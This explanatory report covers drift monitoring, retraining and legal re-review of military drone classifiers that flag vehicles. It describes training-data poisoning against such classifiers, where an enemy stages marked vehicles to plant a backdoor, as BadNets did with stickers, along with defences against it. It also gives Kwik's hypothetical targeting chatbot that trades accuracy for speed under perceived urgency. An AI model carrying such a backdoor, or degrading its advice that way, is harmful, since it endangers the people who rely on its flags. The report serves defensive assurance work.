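Podkopaev and Ramdas built a monitor that ignores harmless changes. It needs the true classes of at least some inputs, and it raises an alarm when

lower bound on current error > upper bound on error at release + tolerance

The lower bound stays valid however often the team recalculates it. In one test, a classifier of handwritten digits received several kinds of distorted image in batches of 50. Only moving the digits within the image consistently harmed the classifier, although to a person this looks like the mildest distortion. In a similar test on colour photographs with three levels of fog, only the thickest fog consistently did harm.

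If the error rate changes over time, the method tracks the average error since monitoring began, as does the method of Zhang and colleagues. A long period of low error can then hide a later failure. If a classifier has an error rate of 5% for 300 days and then 20%, the average takes another 150 days to pass 10%. Starting a new test at every step avoids this, but it replaces the lifetime limit on false alarms with only a minimum average time between them.

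*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces a faster monitor that adapts to mild input shifts. Its weighted conformal martingale gives old examples more weight if they resemble the new data, so a move from woodland to open fields need not raise an alarm. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. If both signal a change, the inputs have probably shifted too far for the weights to correct, but if only the first does, the cause is probably concept shift.

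On medical-spending data with a concept shift, the weighted martingale detected the change after an average of 116 cases, compared with 537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, with both under a 1% lifetime limit on false alarms. On two other datasets, the weighted martingale was three to five times as fast. An ordinary conformal martingale was about as fast as the weighted one, but it also raised an alarm after a harmless shift that the weighted one adapted to, so the benefit of the weights is fewer needless alarms. Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theory because earlier versions of the paper omitted a condition about the order of past data.

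These delays are less impressive for a drone, because the monitor requires the true class of every case it counts, and identifying 116 vehicles is as much work as a full labelled audit.

Small losses of accuracy remain hard to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that smaller increases in error take longer to detect on average. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a monitor for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents detected 31% of changes when the miss rate exceeded the allowed level by two percentage points, and 99.6% when it exceeded that level by four. A single limit on false alarms covers all later versions of the system and does not reset with each update. An army that often retrains its classifiers would benefit from the same rule.

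### Video frames and convoys

A monitor that counted every video frame separately could raise an alarm over one odd-looking lorry. Counting each vehicle once prevents that, but military vehicles often travel in convoys, so they are not independent samples. If the 200 vehicles a day come in groups of five, and the correlation within a group is 0.5, they provide only as much information as about 67 independent vehicles. A threshold of 0.06 would then produce a false alarm roughly every ten days instead of every 40.

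Martingales have the same problem. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) used a martingale to monitor forecasts of quantities such as electricity use and weather. Each forecast covered 96 time steps and shared 95 of them with the next. With a 5% limit on false alarms, no more than about 7 of the 135 runs should have raised one, but all 135 did.

Some of those alarms may have been genuine, because real data do change. But Han and Qu also ran the whole system on artificial data with no drift, and it raised false alarms in all 60 runs. When they gave the same martingale independent scores, it raised an alarm in at most 1 run in 60. The martingale's mathematics was sound, but the system's scores didn't meet its assumptions.

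Han and Qu recommend running the monitor on data without drift, exactly as it will be used in practice, and reporting how many alarms it raises. The drone team could replay flights made between two successful audits. If the alarm goes off every few days, the team should raise the threshold or use fewer, more widely spaced vehicles.

### Seasons and slow drift

Suppose the flagged share is normally 0.22 on weekdays but 0.17 at weekends, when more civilians are on the road. Each weekend day adds 0.22 − 0.17 − 0.015 = 0.035 to the sum, so an alarm goes off nearly every Sunday. The team can avoid this by using a separate normal value for weekends. Winter and summer also need separate values, but the team can't set them until it has data from both seasons.

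Some newer monitors ignore specified kinds of change. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes a monitor that tests whether the data have left a user-defined range of acceptable conditions. False alarms stayed below the limit in every case where the data remained within the range. The range could include ordinary seasonal variation, but a wide range might also make the monitor ignore the effects of a new camouflage net.

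*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor for credit models that takes each month's number of defaults as given, so a recession that raises defaults overall doesn't count as drift by itself. A drone monitor that similarly ignored the total number of flags would avoid alarms when traffic changed, but would also miss a loss of recall that reduced flags evenly across all kinds of vehicle.

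Comparing each day with the average of the previous 30 days lets the normal value follow the seasons, but it can hide slow drift because the baseline moves too. If the flagged share falls by 0.0005 a day, it drops from 0.22 to 0.12 in 200 days. The 30-day average stays only about 0.008 above the current day's value, which is less than the allowance, so the sum never builds up. With the normal value fixed at 0.22, the alarm would come on day 45.

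Farran's own monitor has a similar weakness. It compares each new result with all earlier ones, so the signal fades as post-change data enter the reference set. The safest baseline is a fixed set of images from the last successful audit in the same season.

### Small samples from rare missions

Some drones fly only once a month and see 50 vehicles per mission. To combine missions of different sizes, the team can run the cumulative sum on the number of missing flags instead of the daily share. At 200 vehicles a day, the threshold of 0.06 equals 12 flags. If the share falls to 0.19, each vehicle adds 0.015 to the sum, so the alarm is raised after 800 vehicles, or 16 monthly missions. A collapse to 0.09 would raise an alarm on the third mission. The validity limit of 2.2 months would expire before either alarm.

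The population stability index is especially unreliable with so few vehicles. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran it and four other detectors on census data for 30 simulated days without drift. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days when there were 50 people a day, and on an average of 1.6 days when there were 200. Maximum mean discrepancy rarely gave false alarms but detected almost none of the changes that Singh introduced. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a rarely flown classifier still works, and the team has to rely on audits and time limits.

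### Setting the threshold from costs

The right threshold depends on how much harm a failed classifier does before anyone notices, and on how much a needless alarm costs. Let A be the average time to a false alarm, D the detection delay, m the average time between real changes, and c the cost of a false alarm, measured in days of undetected failure. The cost for each real change is then approximately

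c · m/A + D

Suppose real changes come every 300 days. If an alarm grounds the drone and leaves convoys unprotected, a false alarm might do as much harm as five days of undetected failure. If an alarm only makes analysts check 30 unflagged vehicles, a false one might do as much harm as a fifth of a day of undetected failure.

| Threshold | False alarms in 300 days | Total cost if c = 5 | Total cost if c = 0.2 |
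|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 27 | 137 | 7.8 |
| 0.06 | 7.5 | 42 | 5.7 |
| 0.10 | 1.5 | 14 | 7.2 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 11 | 10 |

Of these thresholds, 0.15 is best for grounding the drone and 0.06 is best for the quick check. The team can use both on the same chart, asking analysts to investigate at the lower threshold and restricting the classifier at the higher one.

The estimates of how much harm false and late alarms do are guesses, but writing them down lets a commander dispute them. A monitoring engineer who sets the threshold alone may care most about avoiding false alarms, while the soldiers in the convoy suffer the consequences of a late one.

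### Alarm fatigue

At a threshold of 0.06, the team gets 7.5 false alarms for every real one, so about 12% of alarms are correct, compared with 80% at a threshold of 0.15. As with the precision of the classifier's flags, the share of alarms that are correct falls as real changes become rarer.

Singh warns that engineers start to ignore or disable alarms that go off too often, but does not measure this. Hospitals have more experience with this problem. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, cited estimates that 85% to 99% of alarms from medical devices required no action. It had also received reports of 80 deaths in alarm-related incidents over three and a half years.

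Ignoring alarms makes the delay longer than the team calculated, because it lasts until somebody reacts. Suppose the quick check takes two hours and the first six alarms are false. An analyst may skip the seventh, which could be the one caused by nets. The team should record the cause of each alarm and raise the threshold if too many are false. If several alarms in a row have no recorded cause, people have probably stopped checking them.

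## Restricting, retraining and re-approving the classifier

After a confirmed alarm, a failed audit or an expired time limit, the officer in charge can keep the classifier in use while people check its work more closely, stop using it in the affected conditions, go back to an earlier version, or withdraw it. Each of these can take effect within hours. Retraining takes much longer, so the officer has to choose one of these even if a better version is on its way.

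In the August 2027 audit, the example classifier missed half of the netted vehicles, and the officer withdrew its approval in the district where the enemy was using nets. The brigade there still needs to know what is on the roads.

### Closer human checking

Closer checking works best against false positives. If a new fleet of aid lorries doubles the false-positive rate, analysts can look at each flagged vehicle and dismiss the flags on lorries. But the classifier's output may sway them. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists judged mammograms alongside ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group was right about 80% of the time when the rating was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%. Analysts should therefore record their own judgement before they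 see the classifier's output.

Checking flags doesn't recover missed targets, so analysts also have to watch the video itself. Suppose they find 60% of netted vehicles on their own and the classifier finds 50%. If their misses are unrelated, together they find 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. But a good net hides a vehicle from both, and in the worst case the classifier finds only vehicles the analysts also find, so the total stays at 60%. The team can measure the overlap by having analysts watch the audit flights without seeing the flags.

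### Excluding the affected conditions

An audit that reports each condition separately shows what to exclude, but the cause of a failure is often unclear at first. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) gives a hypothetical case in which autonomous drones kill several civilians because the software misreads a local clothing pattern seen from a certain angle. Testing had missed the flaw, and commanders in the area know only that the victims were local civilians.

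Until someone has confirmed what causes a classifier's errors, restrictions on its use should cover the broadest plausible explanation. Kwik considers three commanders' choices reasonable: one stops using the drones, another flies them only where reconnaissance has found no local civilians, and a third uses them only to intercept attacks where no civilians are present. He rejects a fourth commander's choice to fly them wherever nobody is wearing distinctive clothing, because nobody has confirmed that clothing causes the errors.

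The same reasoning applies to the nets. If every missed vehicle was under a green net beside a wood, the cause might be the colour, the wood or nets in general. Excluding only green nets would be a guess. Excluding the whole district loses more coverage, which gives the team a reason to find the cause quickly.

### Going back to an earlier version

Reverting to an earlier version helps when an update caused the fault, for example if recall collapses the day after a new release. It also helps if the team suspects that someone tampered with the latest training images. It won't help against nets, because the earlier version was probably trained on even fewer examples of them.

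The best evidence for whether to revert to the old version is a test of both versions on the same recent labelled images. A team that runs its original release on every new audit already has the results. To revert, the team also needs to have kept everything the old version depended on, including the cut-off for a flag and the video software. The old version may not suit the unit's current cameras if they have changed since it was last used. If the old version's training data expired in June, reverting to it in August does not renew them.

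### Withdrawing the classifier

The UK Ministry of Defence's policy *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires the ministry's staff to take an operational system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, and to keep it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

Withdrawal is the right choice when recall is below the floor and nobody can separate the conditions where the classifier works from those where it doesn't, or when nobody can explain the failure. Kwik goes further in another hypothetical, about a chatbot that advises officers on targets and gives faster, less accurate answers when it detects urgency in their questions. Even after engineers find the cause, he would withdraw the chatbot for more testing because, unlike a cracked lens, this fault raises doubts about the rest of the system, which might react to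 other emotions too.

### Who decides, and what if there is nothing better?

Any drone crew or analyst who sees something wrong should be able to suspend the classifier at once, but only the officer who approved it, or someone more senior, should be able to lift the suspension. The developers should supply evidence for that decision but not make it, because they have a stake in the product. Under JSP 936, the level of approval required rises with the ethical risk that remains after safeguards, and some cases go to ministers.

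A commander may have no better alternative to the classifier. For such cases, the UK Ministry of Defence allows the argument that AI replacing an existing method should pose no greater risk than that method. The two must be compared under the same conditions. If analysts find 60% of vehicles in the open but only 40% under nets, a classifier that finds half of the netted vehicles may still be worth keeping to warn a convoy. A strike is different because the commander can usually hold fire, and the need for a quick result doesn't remove the legal duty to verify the target.

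Any such permission should name the mission, end within days and include the measured recall for users. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone systems on 28 September 2026, directing officials to weigh the risk of delay and to issue interim or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. Urgency alone does not meet that condition, but an official who refuses a request has to sign an explanation, which makes approval easier than refusal. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

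The memo also stops the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to the Pentagon release in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. An enemy can make a classifier unreliable by changing tactics, even if the system, configuration and use stay the same, so the services would need to count such a change as material to repeat the review.

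### When retraining is unnecessary

A team facing pure prevalence shift can correct the classifier's scores without retraining it. It converts each score to odds and calculates

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

where π is the prevalence of targets. If prevalence drops from 20% to 2%, the odds shrink to about 8% of what they were. A vehicle with a score of 0.90 had odds of 9 to 1. Its odds are now about 0.73 to 1, so its corrected score is 0.42. The correction makes the classifier no better at telling tanks from lorries, but it stops an analyst from treating 0.90 as near certainty. It assumes that the scores were calibrated and that both classes look the same as before.

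Nets change what a target looks like, so the developers need new examples.

### Labelling the new images

The team can seek out images of hard cases for training, such as netted tanks and aid lorries, but for testing it needs a random sample of images whose true classes are established as in any labelled audit.

Letting the classifier label the images would save a lot of work, but it would train the next version to repeat the old mistakes. Suppose 1,000 new vehicles include 100 netted tanks, and the classifier flags 50 of them. If the team uses the flags as labels, the other 50 enter the training set as civilian vehicles. If the test labels come from the flags too, the test will count it as correct when the new version misses such tanks. Having people correct only the flagged images would not fix this, because nobody would check the 50 missed tanks.

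The choice of flight routes can have a similar effect. In 2018, Ensign and colleagues analysed software that sends police patrols to the areas with the most recorded crime. Patrols record crime where they are, so the software sends more patrols there. In the researchers' mathematical model, nearly all patrols can end up in one area whatever the true crime rates. If a brigade flies its drones mainly where they found targets last month, most of its new training images will come from places the classifier already handles well, so some flights should follow random routes.

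### Images staged by the enemy

An enemy that knows the team retrains on field images can plant misleading ones. It might paint a white stripe on empty farm lorries and drive them under the drone for weeks. Analysts would correctly label the lorries harmless, and the next version of the classifier might learn that a white stripe means "harmless". The enemy could then paint the stripe on its missile launchers. Rechecking the labels would not expose the trick, because they would all be correct.

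Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated a cruder version of the attack in *BadNets* (2017), using false labels. They trained a network to recognise street signs normally but to classify a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed-limit sign. After they retrained the network for another task, the sticker still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average. Retraining a compromised classifier on clean images may therefore not remove the weakness.

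The team can record which flight and which labeller each image came from, and limit how many images come from any one road. It can train a second copy of the classifier without the newest batch and see where the two copies disagree. It can also search for markings that appear far more often in one class than in the other, paint them on its own vehicles and test the classifier on those vehicles. A standard test set won't reveal that the classifier relies on a marking unless the set includes that marking. JSP 936 requires staff to assure and record where data came from, and the Department of Defense manual on testing AI requires survivability tests to include data poisoning.

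### Testing the old conditions again

A network that learns from new examples can get worse at what it did before, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore requires tests of both existing behaviour (*regression tests*) and new behaviour after an update.

Suppose the team compares both versions on the same 300 targets.

| | Targets | Found by the old version | Found by the new version |
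|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 100 | 95 | 94 |
| Under trees | 100 | 90 | 78 |
| Under nets | 100 | 50 | 82 |
| All | 300 | 235 (78%) | 254 (85%) |

Overall recall has risen above the floor of 0.80, but recall under trees has fallen below it. To check whether the drop under trees could be luck, the team looks only at the vehicles on which the two versions disagree. Under trees, the new version missed 17 targets that the old one found and found 5 that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

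The developers could add more images of vehicles under trees and retrain. In the meantime, the drone could run both the old and retrained versions and flag a vehicle if either does. That would find 95 of the 100 targets under trees and at least 82 of those under nets. If each version has a false-positive rate of 0.05, the combined rate could be as high as 0.10, and the drone would need enough computing power for both.

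A field trial can follow, in which the new version runs on a few drones while analysts continue to see only the old version's answers. If the versions disagree on 300 of 10,000 vehicles, people can find out which is better by identifying only those 300. This comparison doesn't reveal the targets that both versions miss, so it can't replace an audit.

### A new statement and a new limit

Each approved version needs its own statement of applicability. Nets can move to the "covered and tested" column, listed with the number of netted vehicles and the kinds of net. If recall under trees is still 0.78, woodland has to move out of that column.

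The new validity limit runs from the date of the test images, as it does after any audit. The team has to estimate the new version's rate of decline from scratch. The drift monitor also needs a new baseline, because the new version's scores will have a different distribution and comparing them with the old ones could raise an alarm on the first day.

### Fast updates against independent tests

While testers examine the new version, the old one goes on missing netted tanks, or the district has no classifier at all. Releasing the update untested could be worse. Let p be the chance that the update has a serious fault, H the harm that a faulty update does each day, L the number of days before anyone notices, b the daily benefit of a good update and d the number of days that testing takes. If testing catches every serious fault, it is worth the wait when

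p · H · L > (1 − p) · b · d

Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and a day with a faulty update does five times as much harm as a day with a good one does good. If a fault would go unnoticed for 30 days, up to 17 days of testing are worthwhile. If the unit would notice it within three days, less than two days of testing are worthwhile. Good monitoring after release therefore allows shorter testing before it, but only for faults that the monitor can detect. Missed targets take the longest to notice. A faulty update also does much more harm per day if it directs fire than if it only prompts an analyst to look.

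Most of the inputs are guesses, but the formula shows where to save time. Replaying stored images through a new version takes hours. Finding and identifying new netted vehicles can take weeks, so testers should start collecting images of them as soon as the nets appear, while the developers are still working on the update. In the network-traffic study, the retrained model needed an update every eleven days on average, so a process that took a month per update could not have kept up.

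### Agreeing the tests in advance

American medical regulation offers a way to shorten the wait. Since December 2022, the law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their risks and benefits. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can release an update that follows it without a new application. The guidance is advice, but the law and the limits of an approved plan are binding.

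A plan for the drone might allow retraining on new kinds of concealment for vehicle types that the statement already covers. It would set a pass mark for every old and new condition, and require testing by people who don't work for the developer. Adding missile launchers, fitting a thermal camera or using the classifier's flags to direct weapons fire would fall outside the plan and need full approval.

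The FDA wants planned changes to be specific, but nobody can describe the enemy's next trick in advance. An army could still agree on the test procedure beforehand, although someone would have to judge whether the procedure covers a new trick.

### European aviation guidance and the EU AI Act

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper covers models that engineers train before approval and then freeze, and excludes learning during operation. The agency asks applicants to record data in service and to check that their design assumptions still hold, using target values, thresholds and evaluation periods that they set themselves.

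The concept paper is only guidance, and in November 2025 the agency began consulting on more formal specifications. But Europe's ordinary certification rules already bind manufacturers. They classify changes to an approved aircraft design as minor or major, with stricter approval for major changes. A retrained model has to go through that process like any other change.

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and once its duties for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. A substantial modification will require a new conformity assessment. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider specified and had assessed at the start don't count as substantial, an approach similar to the FDA's. The Act also requires providers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later learning,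 as they would if the drone's flags became its training labels.

None of this applies to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. If a police force borrowed the drone's classifier, the exclusion would not cover that use.

### American military rules

The Department of Defense manual from December 2024 requires every programme's test strategy to include a plan for monitoring changes in design or environment that may require more testing. The programme manager must set criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. Testers must "enable timely detection of data drift" and state in their plans how often the developers train the model and which regression tests follow.

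The manual's wording on reverting to an earlier version is weaker. Testers must support the monitoring and governance of fielded systems, but the manual gives the ability to revert as one example of how, so a programme that can't revert could argue that it complies. The manual also doesn't define "timely" or set a numerical interval for any check, so one programme could check for drift daily and another yearly.

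The manual depends heavily on independent testers, but in May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's top test office, which issued the manual, by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The office also has to approve exceptions to the manual for the programmes it oversees.

In September 2026, Hegseth began a reorganisation of autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a new portfolio office to watch for developmental testing, and a joint task force to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. Testers who work beside the units that use a drone may learn about new enemy tactics sooner. But they will find it harder to hold a drone back if the task force is under pressure to deploy quickly. A Senate bill would also give a proposed robotics command its own operational test authority.

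A separate policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials review such a weapon before development and again before fielding. The clause that Kwik quotes requires a new review for a variant of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what they approved. This list is much like a statement of applicability. But the directive doesn't define "substantially", and because the clause is about variants, it is unclear whether an unchanged weapon needs a new review when the enemy starts using nets. The example classifier doesn't need this review as long as its flags only go to an analyst.

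Directive 3000.09 is due to change. In June 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security that replaced an earlier one and its guidance, and named assurance as one of its four aims (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). It ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* appeared in July. The yearly review covers the policy's text, so it doesn't set an interval for checking a weapon or its training data.

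### British policy

JSP 936 requires staff to monitor at a "contextually appropriate rate" whether a system is still within its operational design domain, and at an "appropriate rate" whether it still performs acceptably. Before anyone reuses a retrained model, the risk owner must have enough information about its assumptions and known weaknesses. Users must take part in testing after retraining. The boards of the ministry's main organisations must submit a statement of ethical assurance for their AI every year, but this covers a whole organisation and doesn't set a date for checking any one classifier.

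The policy distinguishes between "must" and "should". For example, extra expert checks on risky decisions are only a "should". Where a project can't meet a requirement, staff may adapt it if they assess and manage the added risk.

### Legal review of an updated weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The article binds states that have joined the protocol, including Britain. The United States hasn't joined, but Pentagon policy separately requires legal reviews. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty extends to software that only advises people, such as the example classifier.

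The treaty doesn't say when an updated model counts as new, and the threshold remains unsettled. A lawyer writing for Pump Court Chambers, a group of British barristers, argues that a system can become new if an update changes how it selects targets, or if it is used in a different environment or against a different class of target. The lawyer advises developers to keep a precise log of what changed between releases, so that a state can repeat its review quickly.

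Countries differ on when a weapon must be reviewed again. According to Kwik, Australia reviews modifications of existing weapons, and Britain reviews again when a system's use or capability changes. Belgium also reviews again when relevant new information emerges after a review. Retraining an armed drone's classifier to recognise netted tanks would probably trigger a review in Australia and Britain. If tanks start appearing under nets but the software stays the same, the change would probably not trigger a review in Australia and might not in Britain, but a failed audit would be relevant new information in Belgium.

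| Provision | Who must follow it | Interval between checks |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | States that have joined the protocol | None |
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | Pentagon programmes | None; each programme sets its own triggers |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon, for autonomous weapons | None |
| JSP 936 | UK defence ministry staff | "Appropriate rate" |
| FDA change control plans | Manufacturers with an approved plan; the guidance only advises | Set in the plan |
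| European aviation concept paper | Nobody; advice to applicants | Chosen by the applicant |
| EU AI Act | Civilian providers and users of high-risk systems | None; monitoring throughout the system's life |

### Kwik's iterative review

Most of these rules call for a new review when the weapon or its use changes. In Kwik's case of the misread clothing, the software and the surroundings stayed the same. People learned about a flaw that had been there from the start. He proposes an "iterative review" that would also cover such discoveries. Approval would always be provisional, and reviewers would keep collecting field data after adoption and revise their legal assessment as it came in. Reviewers might, for example, ban drone flights in regions where the clothing is common.

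He presents this as good practice and accepts that the law doesn't yet require it, since Article 36 mentions no stage after adoption. It would be expensive, because a state would need permanent monitoring and staff to issue new reviews. It would also be slow. In his example the harm happens within a month, and an institution would probably take longer than that to change its assessment. He therefore wants units to share reports with each other and with their superiors, so that commanders can act before the lawyers finish a new review. One platoon would probably dismiss a single wrongful killing as an accident, but reports from several platoons would show a pattern.

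Current practice falls well short of this. Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan, who found that American assessments after strikes get too few resources and often use incomplete data. Most focus on whether the strike achieved its military aim, and civilian harm gets little attention.

A harder objection is that provisional approval accepts that an accident may happen before a flaw is found. Kwik answers that no test can cover every situation, so a reviewer can only judge on the information reasonably available at the time. That is a fair defence if testing could not have found the flaw, but a poor one if soldiers had already photographed nets and nobody tested the classifier on them before fielding it.

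The proposal also depends on people noticing failures. A strike on civilians often has witnesses, but nobody reports a tank that the classifier overlooked, so the reviewers would still need labelled audits.
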